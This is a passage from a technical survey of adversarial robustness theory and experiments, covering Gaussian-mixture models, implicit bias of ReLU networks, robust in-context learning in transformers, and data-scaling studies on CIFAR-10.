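where σ_min(B) is the smallest nonzero singular value of B. The Bayes classifier then has almost the lowest possible robust error as well as the lowest standard error, so the conflict between them disappears.

Suppose the model is linear (φ is the identity), each coordinate of x has unit noise, and the nonzero singular values of B all equal √(d/k). The classifier can then recover z exactly from x, and an ℓ2 perturbation of length ε shifts the recovered z by at most ε√(k/d), so the robust error is Φ(−(‖μ‖₂ − ε√(k/d))). With ‖μ‖₂ = 2 and ε = 1, the robust error is 15.9% when k = d and 2.9% when d = 100k, while the standard error is 2.3% in both cases.

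Part of this improvement comes from the scaling, which keeps the noise in each coordinate fixed, so the total signal grows with d while the adversary's Euclidean budget doesn't. For an ℓ∞ adversary, whose Euclidean reach grows like √d, the condition in this example becomes ε√k → 0. Adding coordinates without reducing k then gives no further protection.

Low-dimensional data don't protect every classifier. Javanmard and Mehrabi show that a classifier using only the first coordinate of x has a boundary error above a fixed positive value, whatever k and d are. It can't average out a perturbation because it doesn't use the other coordinates.

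A learner doesn't need to know B to benefit, however. In the linear case, adversarial training with a strictly decreasing loss also drives the boundary error to zero under the same condition. With an ℓ2 attack, any part of w outside the k-dimensional subspace leaves the clean scores unchanged but increases the damage from the attack, so training removes it. In simulations with d = 100, n = 300 and several nonlinear choices of φ, the boundary error also fell as d/k grew. The standard error can still be high when the boundary error is zero, because the boundary error measures only the extra harm from the attack.

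They also fitted Gaussian mixtures to the MNIST zeros and sixes and generated new images from them, so that they could calculate the Bayes classifier exactly. They tested one generated six for each number of latent dimensions, and the classifier first failed at an ℓ2 budget of 22.6 with 1 dimension, 11 with 10 and 7 with 100. These budgets may overstate its robustness, because the perturbations came from attacks on a separate neural network and a direct attack on the Bayes classifier might have succeeded with smaller ones.

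### More random features

A linear model has one parameter per dimension of the data, which makes it hard to tell what extra parameters do. Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, separated the number of parameters from the dimension by using a random features model with N units in its fixed first layer. The task is regression, with y equal to a linear function of x plus noise.

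Hassani and Javanmard derived an asymptotic formula for the worst ℓ2 perturbation of this network. They then proved that the random features give the same robust error as Gaussian features with matching correlations, which allowed them to apply the min-max theorem.

Without an attack, the error peaked when N equaled n and was lowest for an infinitely wide network. With an attack, extra width generally increased the robust error. At n/d = 3 with no label noise, the best network for attack budgets up to 0.5 had finite width but still more parameters than examples. With a budget of 0.1 and 100 or more examples per dimension, the robust error in one plotted setting rose with every increase in N/n.

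At n/d = 3 and budgets of 1 or more, adversarial training did worse at every width than a model that always predicts zero. An adversary can't change a constant prediction, and the trained network overfits the attacked training examples.

Vilucchio and colleagues found that the effect of extra parameters on a classifier's robustness depends on how robustness is measured. In their model, where the features are transformations of hidden variables, more parameters can improve overall robustness while making some subsets of inputs more vulnerable. The trends for consistent attacks can also reverse when the number of parameters becomes extremely large.

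## Neural networks trained on Gaussian clusters

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023), Frei, Vardi and colleagues proved that standard training produces fragile neural networks on a Gaussian mixture with many clusters in each class, even when the data permit a robust classifier and there are enough examples to find it. They attribute the fragility to the training method.

### The cluster model

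The data consist of k Gaussian clusters, each with its own center and one label shared by all its points. The centers have length √d and are nearly orthogonal, and the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation σ of at most 1. With one cluster per class, this is an ordinary two-class mixture whose midpoint lies away from the origin.

Dividing all distances by √d makes results easier to compare. Every center then has length 1, and any two centers are about √2 apart. The lengths below use this scale.

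The networks have one hidden layer:

f(x) = the sum over j of vⱼ · max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

Each term is a neuron, which outputs zero unless wⱼ·x + bⱼ is positive. The function max(0, t) is the ReLU activation. Training minimizes the logistic or exponential loss by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

A wide network can fit its training data in many ways, and the training method's tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others is called its implicit bias. Earlier theorems show that once the average loss falls below 1/n, the weights converge in direction to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions of the max-margin problem, which is to find the smallest weights that give every training example a signed score of at least 1. Unlike a linear classifier's weights, a network's weights can satisfy these conditions without being the best solution.

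### Accurate, fragile and avoidable

Frei and colleagues prove that every network of this kind classifies almost all new inputs correctly, given at least k ln²(d) training examples, which is roughly the number needed to sample every cluster. The result holds for any number of neurons, so even a very wide network doesn't overfit harmfully.

They also construct a robust network for the same data by hand. It has one neuron per cluster, which points at the cluster's center and has a negative offset that keeps it switched off for all other clusters. This network is accurate and withstands any change to the input of ℓ2 length up to 1/8.

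When there are many clusters, gradient flow never converges to a network this robust. If each class has a fixed share of the clusters, then for every network that gradient flow can converge to, changing the input by order 1/√k is enough to cause a misclassification on almost every input.

More data wouldn't help, because the theorem holds for sample sizes up to a limit that grows faster than any power of d. The training examples already contain the necessary information. When the clusters are tight, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example also withstands changes of constant length.

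The successful attack is the same for every input in a class. It subtracts a little of every center in the correct class and adds a little of every center in the wrong one. Because it depends only on the distribution, it also works against networks trained on different samples. The attack in Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound transferred only between models with the same training set. This result is therefore closer to the transfer that Szegedy and colleagues observed.

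Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) earlier proved a similar result, in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, for training points that are themselves nearly orthogonal. That assumption keeps the number of training points n below the dimension d, and their theorem covers only attacks on the training points.

With σ = 1 and exactly orthogonal centers, Frei and colleagues' theorems apply to ten clusters only if the dimension d is above about 50 million. The theorems' conditions also imply that a linear classifier can separate the classes, but Frei and colleagues conjecture that their results don't require this. Simulations described below show the same fragility with 2,000 dimensions.

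### An example with 100 clusters

Suppose there are 100 clusters, 50 in each class, with no noise. Let the centers be the coordinate directions, so that an input from the first positive cluster is (1, 0, …, 0). One accurate network has just two neurons:

f(x) = max(0, sum of the positive coordinates) − max(0, sum of the negative coordinates)

Here a "positive" coordinate is one that belongs to a positive cluster. The output for the example input is 1. An adversary can subtract 0.01 from every positive coordinate and add 0.01 to every negative one. The positive sum then falls to 0.5, the negative sum rises to 0.5, and the output is zero. The change has length 0.01 × √100 = 0.1.

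The attacked input is still clearly closest to its own center, since its first coordinate is 0.99 and the others are 0.01 or −0.01. A nearest-center rule fails only when the adversary moves the input halfway to a center of the other class, a distance of √2/2, or about 0.71.

Even if each center has its own neuron, the adversary can raise all 50 negative coordinates slightly, and the effects accumulate if the network adds up the plain ReLU outputs. Squaring each neuron's output prevents this. Raising 50 coordinates by b each then adds only 50b² to the negative side, which is the squared length of that part of the attack, so the adversary gains nothing by spreading the budget over many clusters. The next table gives the smallest change that reduces the output to zero.

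| Clusters | Two neurons, one per class | One ReLU neuron per center | One squared ReLU neuron per center |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.71 |

With one cluster per class, all three networks are as robust as possible. They are less robust than they could be only when a class contains several clusters that the labels don't distinguish.

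No linear classifier can do better than the two-neuron network when the classes have equal numbers of clusters. Frei and colleagues prove that trained ReLU networks share this weakness. Together, the neurons for the positive class have a large component along every positive center, and those for the negative class have a large component along every negative center. The output therefore responds to all k directions at once, although a single cluster determines the correct label.

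### Changing the activation

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, trace this behavior to the start of training. If the initial weights are very small, the neurons' weight vectors first rotate and only later grow, so their early directions determine the final classifier.

In one family of activations, a neuron outputs max(0, w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1). With p = 1, this is the ordinary ReLU. For inputs of length 1, it equals the ReLU output multiplied by the (p − 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between the neuron's weight vector w and the input x, so a larger p shrinks the output more when the two are less aligned.

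Early in training, a positive neuron turns toward a weighted sum of the positive centers that activate it, and away from any negative centers that do. The weight on each center is proportional to that same power of the cosine. Suppose a neuron has cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 with two positive centers and is perpendicular to the rest:

- With p = 1 the two centers pull equally, and the neuron turns toward their average.
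- With p = 2 they pull in the ratio 0.8 to 0.6, which is the direction the neuron already has, so it doesn't turn.
- With p = 3 they pull in the ratio 0.64 to 0.36, and the neuron turns toward the closer center.

Min and Vidal proved a version of this for training data that consist of the exact centers. A positive neuron close to the average of its class moves closer when p = 1 and moves away when p is 3 or more. They conjectured that training to completion on noisy clusters produces the two-neuron classifier when p = 1, and one neuron direction per center when p is 3 or somewhat higher. If p is too large, nearly all outputs vanish and training stalls.

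In a simulation with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, the important neurons aligned with the two class averages when p = 1 and with the ten cluster centers when p = 3. The p = 3 network was much more robust, although neither network was trained on adversarial examples.

In *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, Min and Vidal (2025) proved the conjecture for p above 2. The proof assumes tight clusters, equal numbers of training examples from each cluster, small initial weights and a squared loss. According to the paper, another group has proved the ReLU half.

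The 2025 paper also shows that √2/2 is a limit for any classifier, since at that budget the robust error is at least the share of clusters in the smaller class. The Bayes classifier comes arbitrarily close to this limit as the dimension grows, because on tight clusters it picks the nearest center. Accuracy and robustness therefore don't conflict here, and a network that matched the Bayes classifier closely enough would be robust without adversarial training.

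With 12 positive and 8 negative clusters in 2,000 dimensions, a two-layer ReLU network, a four-layer network, a tanh network and logistic regression were all much less robust than the network with p = 3.

The new activation works because it suits clustered data. It is an example of how an architecture could supply prior knowledge about the distribution, as Schmidt and colleagues suggested, but the designer has to know which structure to build in. Higher values of p also made networks more robust when Min and Vidal trained them to tell odd from even MNIST digits, though the neurons didn't learn the individual digits.

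### The feature-compression account

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* that a network can be only about 1/√d as robust as the best classifier. They attribute this to networks basing decisions on a small part of the information in an input, so an adversary needs to change only that part.

Their first theorem concerns d classes in d dimensions. Each class is a single random point with standard normal coordinates, and the network fits the points exactly, outputting 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other. On the original scale, before dividing by √d, two points are about √(2d) apart. A nearest-point rule therefore still classifies a point correctly after any change of length up to about √(d/2), but a change whose length doesn't grow with d can make the network misclassify it.

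The proof treats the network as linear. The output for one class is zero at the other d − 1 points, so it depends only on the part of an input perpendicular to them. Each point has length about √d, but its part perpendicular to the others is only as large as a single standard normal variable. The attack in the proof has a root-mean-square length of 2 for every d. By comparison, the nearest-point rule withstands changes of length about 71 when d = 10,000.

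This gap depends on having as many points as dimensions. Suppose there are only n points and the linear network uses the shortest weight vector that fits them, as gradient descent from zero would with a squared loss. The perpendicular part then has length about √(d − n), and the network is about √(1 − n/d) times as robust as the nearest-point rule. With n = d/2, this ratio is about 71% for any large d. Gao and colleagues also report results for nonlinear networks and for numbers of points that grow exponentially with d, which this calculation doesn't cover.

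The two-neuron network in the 100-cluster example fits their description, because it reduces 100 informative coordinates to two sums. But compression doesn't always cause fragility. For a balanced two-class isotropic mixture and an ℓ2 adversary, the best robust classifier reduces the entire input to one number, its position along μ. Fragility depends on how far the adversary can move the compressed feature relative to the distance between the classes on that feature.

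Gao and colleagues also disagree with Ilyas and colleagues about where non-robust features come from. They argue that a non-robust feature may be a small part of a robust one, so removing it from the data could discard information that a robust classifier needs.

### When the Bayes classifier is fragile

On orthogonal clusters, the Bayes classifier is robust, but ReLU networks do not match its robustness. Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, examined when the Bayes classifier is robust, using two Gaussian classes whose covariance matrices can differ. According to Dobriban and colleagues' summary of the theory, nearly all points are far from the optimal boundary when both classes have the same small, isotropic noise. But if one class has almost no noise in some direction, nearly all of its points are close to the boundary.

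Suppose two Gaussian classes in one dimension both have mean zero, with standard deviations of 0.01 and 1. The Bayes classifier predicts the narrow class between −0.030 and 0.030 and has an error of 1.3% on unperturbed data. Every point it assigns to the narrow class is within 0.031 of the boundary, so an adversary who can move each point by up to 0.031 can make it misclassify every narrow-class example.

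| Interval assigned to the narrow class | Standard error | Robust error, ε = 0.031 |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.030 (Bayes classifier) | 1.3% | 52% |
| ±0.080 | 3.2% | 4.4% |

A robust classifier exists here too, but training only for clean accuracy does not favor it. The Bayes classifier puts its boundary just outside the narrow class, where the wide class has few points, because classifying each of those points correctly lowers the error slightly.

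Richardson and Weiss also built synthetic image datasets for which they could compute the Bayes classifier. Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, learned vulnerable classifiers even on datasets where the Bayes classifier was robust. Support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel learned robust classifiers from the same data. A Gaussian kernel scores an input by its distance from training examples, so these machines probably behave somewhat like the nearest-neighbor rule that is robust on Frei and colleagues' clusters. The comparison supports the view that the network or its training can cause the vulnerability.

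### Learning a robust rule from a prompt

Kumano studies a case where standard training finds the Bayes classifier, but that classifier is the wrong target. The model is a transformer that learns in context. It reads N labeled examples, called demonstrations, and then an unlabeled query, and predicts the query's label without changing its parameters.

Each task is a random rotation of the same Gaussian mixture, with parameters μ and Σ. The transformer is pretrained on T such tasks. In adversarial pretraining, an ℓ2 adversary perturbs each query but not the demonstrations. The test uses a new task, again with clean demonstrations and a perturbed query.

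For a suitable choice of parameters, the robust error on every task exceeds the lowest possible robust error by an amount of order 1/N. Adversarial pretraining that reaches the global minimum of its loss adds a second term:

excess robust error is of order 1/√T + 1/N

The 1/√T term comes from learning the shared rule across tasks, and the 1/N term comes from identifying the new task from its demonstrations. More training tasks can't make up for too few demonstrations, or vice versa. The constants can depend on the dimension d, so the bound doesn't imply that a few demonstrations are enough when d is large.

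Standard pretraining converges to the standard Bayes rule instead, which is why the fixed gap described earlier remains even with unlimited data.

Reaching the global minimum is a strong assumption for a deep model. Kumano proves that gradient flow reaches this minimum when the model has two layers, there are at most two relevant noise levels, and only one matrix in the last layer is trained.

### Why the transformer needs depth

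The guarantee requires at least r layers, where r is the number of different noise variances among the directions in which μ has a component. If the noise is isotropic, r is 1.

Each layer can multiply by the average of xxᵀ over the demonstrations, which contains information about Σ. In Kumano's construction, one layer gives weights proportional to μ. With L layers, the weights can be a combination of μ, Σμ, Σ²μ, …, Σ^(L−1)μ. The robust rule needs the weights (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, which multiply the component of μ with noise variance λ by 1/(λ + τ). If there are r distinct noise variances, matching their multipliers takes r adjustable coefficients, and each layer supplies one.

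The earlier mixture with μ = (1, 0.2) and noise standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 has r = 2. At ε = 0.2, the best robust weights are proportional to

9.70 μ − 8.79 Σμ

Two layers can produce this combination and reach the lowest robust error, 17.5%. One layer can produce only μ itself, which gives 20.2%.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In a simulation with d = 100 and r = 10, ten layers essentially reached the lowest robust error, but two layers came close. A short combination of powers can approximate the right multipliers.

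### What robust pretraining costs

Adversarial pretraining lowers clean accuracy whenever the adversary has a nonzero budget and r is at least 2, even with unlimited tasks and demonstrations. Clean accuracy does not fall when r = 1, which means μ is an eigenvector of Σ.

Kumano also trained ten-layer models on 1,000 simulated tasks, again with d = 100 and r = 10. The next table gives their average accuracies on new tasks.

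| Demonstrations | Standard pretraining, clean | Standard pretraining, robust | Adversarial pretraining, clean | Adversarial pretraining, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.6% | 63.5% | 84.8% | 67.8% |
| 50 | 95.1% | 52.8% | 92.4% | 75.5% |
| 100 | 98.0% | 45.1% | 93.6% | 76.6% |
| 1,000 | 98.4% | 45.1% | 94.0% | 77.6% |

More demonstrations improved the standard model's clean accuracy but seem to have reduced its robust accuracy. A likely reason is that it learned to rely more precisely on the low-noise directions, which an ℓ2 adversary exploits. The standard models' robust accuracies had a standard deviation of up to 21 percentage points between runs, so only the overall fall is meaningful.

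Kumano proves that robust prediction can also need far more demonstrations than standard prediction. The result holds for mixtures in which ‖μ‖₂ is of order √d, the noise is bounded in every direction, and the adversary removes all but a constant amount of the signal. For a fixed excess error and large d, one demonstration is enough for standard prediction, while robust prediction needs on the order of √d demonstrations at any depth.

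Suppose d = 10,000, ‖μ‖₂ = 100 and the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation 1. An ℓ2 adversary with a budget of 98 leaves a signal of 2, so the lowest possible robust error is 2.3%. A simple learner averages the vectors yᵢxᵢ from its demonstrations, and the average points slightly away from μ. This misalignment doesn't affect clean accuracy because the clean score is still large, but losing 2% of that score removes all the signal that remains after the attack.

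| Demonstrations | Clean score, in standard deviations | Score under attack | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.7 | −27.3 | Almost 100% |
| 25 | 98.1 | 0.1 | 48% |
| 50 | 99.0 | 1.0 | 15% |
| 100 | 99.5 | 1.5 | 7% |
| 400 | 99.9 | 1.9 | 3% |

The averaging error lowers the score by about √d/(2N) standard deviations, so N has to grow like √d to keep this reduction constant. If the adversary's budget were 50 instead of 98, one demonstration would give a score of about 21 under attack and almost no robust error. The gap therefore appears only when the adversary can nearly cancel the signal.

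### What linear attention and an ℓ2 budget leave out

Ordinary transformers use softmax attention, which weights the demonstrations by a nonlinear measure of their relevance to the query. Kumano's theorems use linear attention, which makes the prediction a linear function of the query. A linear rule is optimal for these mixtures, so this restriction doesn't reduce performance. It would greatly reduce robustness on the 100-cluster data, where no linear rule withstands a change longer than 0.1. In Kumano's tests on image classes, adversarial pretraining also made six-layer softmax transformers more robust and reduced their clean accuracy somewhat, but the theory doesn't cover them.

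The ℓ2 budget matters because rotating the data doesn't change Euclidean length, so the same formula for the robust weights works in every task, whatever the mixture's orientation. An ℓ∞ budget, however, depends on the coordinate axes. Under that budget, the best robust rule for isotropic noise would soft-threshold the rotated mean, so the coordinates it keeps would change from task to task. Kumano's construction builds its weights from sums and products of the demonstrations, which can't reproduce a sharp threshold exactly, and the theorems give no guarantee against an ℓ∞ adversary.

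## Does the need for more data hold for real images

In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues also tested their prediction on real images. They trained convolutional networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographed house numbers. From each dataset they drew random, class-balanced subsets, with each larger subset containing the smaller ones. At each size they recorded the best accuracy against a given ℓ∞ attack across their training budgets and network sizes.

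On SVHN, standard accuracy leveled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did. A network trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set classified attacked training images almost perfectly, but only 47% of attacked test images correctly. Its standard test accuracy was about 87%, so most of the failure to generalize appeared only under attack. On MNIST, robust test accuracy was around 90%, close to robust training accuracy.

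The largest training budget gave the best robust accuracy against almost every test attack, including weaker ones. This fits the exact predictions for Gaussian data, where the best ℓ∞ training budget typically exceeds the test budget.

The thresholding layer that reduced the amount of data needed on MNIST is a fixed first layer that computes two numbers from each pixel value x:

max(0, x − ε) and max(0, x − (1 − ε))

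If an attacker brightens a black pixel by up to ε, both numbers stay at zero. With this layer, even standard training came close to the best robustness known at the time for ε = 0.1. The original network could have learned such a layer from the data, so adding it supplied prior knowledge that the network would otherwise have needed more images to learn.

The thresholding layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Many pixels in photographs have intermediate values, where a threshold can't separate a perturbation from ordinary variation in color.

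### What the learning curves can show

Robust accuracy can't exceed standard accuracy for any classifier, so reaching a given robust accuracy always takes at least as many images as reaching the same standard accuracy. Only the size of the gap is informative. The late plateau on SVHN is better evidence, because a lower ceiling on robust accuracy wouldn't by itself make the curve level off later.

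Similar curves could appear if the networks were too small to represent a robust rule or if the optimizer failed to find one. The CIFAR-10 result rules out the simplest versions of both explanations, since the network fit the attacked training set. But a network can fit 50,000 images and still be too small to represent a rule that works on all images. A different training method might also generalize better from the same data, as it does on Frei and colleagues' clusters. Experiments can't rule this out because they test only some algorithms, whereas the Gaussian lower bound applies to all of them.

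### Adding unlabeled and generated images

If a shortage of data is the problem, more images should help. Carmon and colleagues tried their label-guessing method on real images, adding 500,000 unlabeled photographs to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Their network has a robust accuracy of 59.5% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defenses with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. A well-known adversarially trained network from 2018 scores 44.0% without extra data, though the two networks also differ in other ways.

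Later researchers used image generators to produce far more data. The next table gives leaderboard scores for CIFAR-10. The models in the first five rows all use the WideResNet-70-16 design, and the model in the last row uses a deeper version.

| Images added to CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.1% |
| Real images from other sources | 65.9% |
| 1 million generated | 64.2% |
| 100 million generated | 66.1% |
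| 50 million from a better generator | 70.7% |
| 300 million from three recent generators | 73.7% |

The first two rows are the most directly comparable because both come from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), where extra images raised robust accuracy by almost nine points. Without any added images, the best score on the leaderboard is still only about 58%.

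The quality of the generator and the size of the network matter as well as the number of images. Fifty million images from a better generator helped more than 100 million from an older one. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), a small network trained with 1 million generated images scored 56.7%, while WideResNet-70-16 scored 64.2% with the same number. This 7.5-point difference is nearly as large as the gain from extra data in the first two rows, so limited capacity is part of the explanation.

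### Where the returns run out

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured these effects together. They trained networks of eight sizes on 5 million to 100 million images from generators of varying quality. They then fitted the formula

loss = A/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E

where N is the number of parameters in the network and D is the number of training images. B and E depend on the quality of the images. The loss combines performance on clean and attacked inputs, and a straight line converts it to robust accuracy.

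The next table gives the accuracies that their fitted constants imply. The images come from their best generator unless stated otherwise. These fits use a slightly weaker attack than AutoAttack, so the accuracies are about one point higher than AutoAttack would give.

| Training images | Parameters | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 316 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 316 million | 65% |
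| 100 million | 316 million | 71% |
| 1 billion | 316 million | 74% |
| 10 billion | 316 million | 76% |
| Unlimited | 316 million | 79% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 84% |
| Unlimited, perfect quality | Unlimited | 90% |

Doubling the data adds more than two points at 5 million images but less than one at 300 million. Even with unlimited data, the network would remain about 11 points short of the final row because of its size and the flaws in the generated images.

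Bartoldson and colleagues used the formula to choose the settings for their best network, which reached 73.7% robust accuracy and 93.7% standard accuracy. They trained it on 500 million samples drawn from 300 million distinct images. They estimate that reaching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as this network needed.

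The predicted ceiling of 90% may be due more to the attack than to the learner. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that the network got wrong, and they often couldn't recognize the labeled object either. If people would classify all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.5%. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had hidden the object or made it look like something else. Excluding those images raises the network's accuracy to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%.

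The study was small, and its participants knew its purpose. If its estimate is roughly right, about 10 points of the error come from the data distribution and the adversary, like the robust Bayes error of a Gaussian mixture, and no amount of training data would remove them.

The record has changed little since. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey from October, still gives 74% as the best result on CIFAR-10, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists the same network as first on RobustBench. MeanSparse, a modified version of that network, scored 75.3% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack lowered this to 73.1%. Training methods can still make a difference when the amount of data is fixed. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports consistent improvements from training classifiers to match an image generator's internal representations,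 as well as training them on its images.

### Which other explanations fail

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, argue that the amount of data is the main limit on robust accuracy. They study ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 36/255, or about 0.14, for pixel values between 0 and 1. An ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image can be 12 times as large in ℓ2 norm.

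They mostly use 1-Lipschitz networks, whose outputs can't change by more than the input does. This gives a certified robust accuracy, a lower bound on accuracy that holds against every attack within the budget. When they trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, each doubling of the data added about five points. They trained for more passes on the smaller subsets, so the total computation stayed the same.

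They then tested several other explanations:

- **Too little computation.** Training for longer on the same images helped much less than adding images, and the benefit faded.
- **Too little capacity.** Their networks could fit the CIFAR-10 training set robustly, and one did so almost perfectly even for perturbations of length 1. Prach and Lampert add that much larger datasets would still need larger networks.
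- **The wrong architecture.** A single architecture reached either 93.2% standard accuracy or 61.7% certified robust accuracy, depending only on the loss function.

They also reject the idea that no classifier can be both accurate and robust, because people are both. This argument is stronger for the small perturbations they allow than for the ℓ∞ attacks that confused participants in Bartoldson and colleagues' study.

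Another experiment suggests why robust learning takes more data. Prach and Lampert split CIFAR-10 images into principal components, ordered from highest to lowest variance, and trained networks on some of the components.

| Components kept | Share of variance | Standard accuracy | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
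| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |

The last 2,560 components contain only 2% of the variance, but a standard network can classify most images from them alone. A robust network can't use them because a small perturbation overwhelms them. The low-noise coordinate in the two-dimensional Gaussian examples had the same weakness. The first 16 components are large enough to withstand an attack, but networks that use them fit the training set and generalize poorly.

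Prach and Lampert prove that this combination can make robust learning require an extremely large amount of data. In their data model, the first d − 1 coordinates are random signs, and the label is some unknown function of those signs. The last coordinate is the label multiplied by a small number δ. A classifier that reads the last coordinate is always right on clean inputs and needs no training data. But an adversary who can change the input by up to δ can set that coordinate to zero, and the learner then has to know the function. A perfectly robust classifier exists, but the function can be any function, so the learner can't infer anything about its value at one combination of signs from its values at others.

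With 30 coordinates, for example, there are about 537 million combinations of signs. A learner with 10 million examples has seen at most 2% of them and can only guess on the rest, so its average robust error is at least 49%. The number of examples needed grows like 2^d, compared with √d in the Gaussian model. But this is a worst case. Photographs have regularities that a learner can exploit, and the theorem doesn't show how much they help.

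Prach and Lampert make a rough estimate of how much data a simple method, the nearest-neighbor classifier, would need on real images. They measured how quickly the distance from a test image to the closest training image shrinks as the dataset grows. At that rate, it would take about 10³¹ images to bring the typical distance down to about 1. A method that generalizes better would need fewer images.

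Their gain of five points per doubling also can't continue for long. At that rate, going from 50,000 images to about 1 million, a little over four doublings, would raise 62% to about 84%. The best result they cite with 1 million generated images is 78.1%, from a larger and more carefully designed system. When they added generated images without enlarging their own 1-Lipschitz networks, the improvement eventually faded.

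### The same number of images, but different robustness

Changing a dataset's images can affect robust accuracy more than adding hundreds of millions of new ones. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, increased the saturation of CIFAR-10 images, which pushes every pixel value toward 0 or 1 but leaves the objects recognizable to people. They retrained and tested a network on the saturated images, with the same training set size and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Its robust accuracy rose from 43.2% to 79.7%, while its clean accuracy fell from 85.4% to 80.0%.

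Blurring the edges of MNIST digits made robustness harder to achieve but barely changed the accuracy of standard training. On Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training gave a robust accuracy of 65.3%. This rose to 86.6% when Ding and colleagues reduced the pictures to outlines, although the outlines contain less information and were harder to classify with standard training.

This rules out any theory in which the number of images alone determines robustness. It is consistent with the Gaussian theory, where the number of examples needed depends on the size of the signal relative to the allowed perturbation, ε. In Schmidt and colleagues' mixture, doubling every coordinate is equivalent to halving ε. The number of examples needed is proportional to ε², so it falls by a factor of four, while standard accuracy doesn't change.

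Saturation has a similar effect on pixels near the middle of the range. At the level that gave 79.7%, values of 0.4 and 0.6 become about 0.09 and 0.91, so the difference between them quadruples while the adversary's budget stays at 0.03. A defender can't gain this advantage by saturating images after an attack, because that would enlarge the perturbation too.

But greater distances between images don't fully explain the result. Ding and colleagues rescaled the black-and-white version of MNIST until its classes were as close together as those of a blurred version. The network kept its original prediction under attack on 98.6% of the rescaled images and 90.3% of the blurred ones. When they varied the training set size, robust accuracy stopped improving at about 27,000 images on the MNIST variants but was still rising with the full training set on the CIFAR-10 variants. They said they had no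 definitive explanation.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a geometric explanation of adversarial examples. For each class, they consider all the inputs that a network assigns to it with at least 90% confidence. In a standard CIFAR-10 network, this region extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while photographs of a single class vary in only about 20. A region that extends in so many dimensions is close to almost every image, so a small perturbation is enough to enter it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust. This explanation is compatible with a shortage of data, since training on more images could shrink the regions.

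### How the measurements compare with the √d prediction

None of these experiments tests the √d prediction. The Gaussian theorem describes how the number of examples needed for a fixed robust error grows with the dimension, d. The scaling studies vary the number of examples, D, but keep the number of pixels fixed. The exponent of 0.23 describes how fast the loss falls as D grows, so it can't confirm or refute the √d prediction.

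In the Gaussian model, the best learner's excess robust error falls at the rate d/n, so doubling the data halves it. Under Bartoldson and colleagues' formula, halving the part of the loss that depends on data takes about 20 times as many images. Real images are therefore much harder to learn from than the Gaussian rate would suggest. The formula covers only adversarial training, so it doesn't show how much of this difficulty is due to the adversary.

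The dataset sizes don't match the theorem's conditions either. The √d gap appears only when there are far fewer examples than coordinates, but CIFAR-10 has about 16 times as many training images as each image has pixel values (3,072). Deep networks have far more parameters than the images have pixels, which may be why they still need more data, but the theorem doesn't cover deep networks.

One could test this directly by training networks on the same scenes at several resolutions, with the same ℓ∞ budget per pixel, and counting the images needed to reach a given robust accuracy. Even then, the results would be hard to interpret, because the theorem assumes independent noise in every coordinate, whereas neighboring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated. Increasing the resolution adds many coordinates but little new variation, and in Javanmard and Mehrabi's latent model, the number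 of underlying dimensions matters more for ℓ∞ robustness than the number of pixels.

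## Does the accuracy conflict hold for real images

Adversarial training usually makes an image classifier less accurate on clean images. The results so far suggest two kinds of explanation. The data distribution may make it impossible for a robust classifier to be as accurate, in which case more data wouldn't help. Or an accurate and robust classifier may exist, but the learner doesn't find it because there are too few examples or the training method is wrong.

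### How much accuracy adversarial training costs

Tsipras and colleagues trained networks against ℓ∞ adversaries of increasing strength and tested each one at its training budget.

| Dataset | Budget ε | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 99.3% | – |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.4% | 95.1% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 97.4% | 89.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 92.2% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% |
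| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% |

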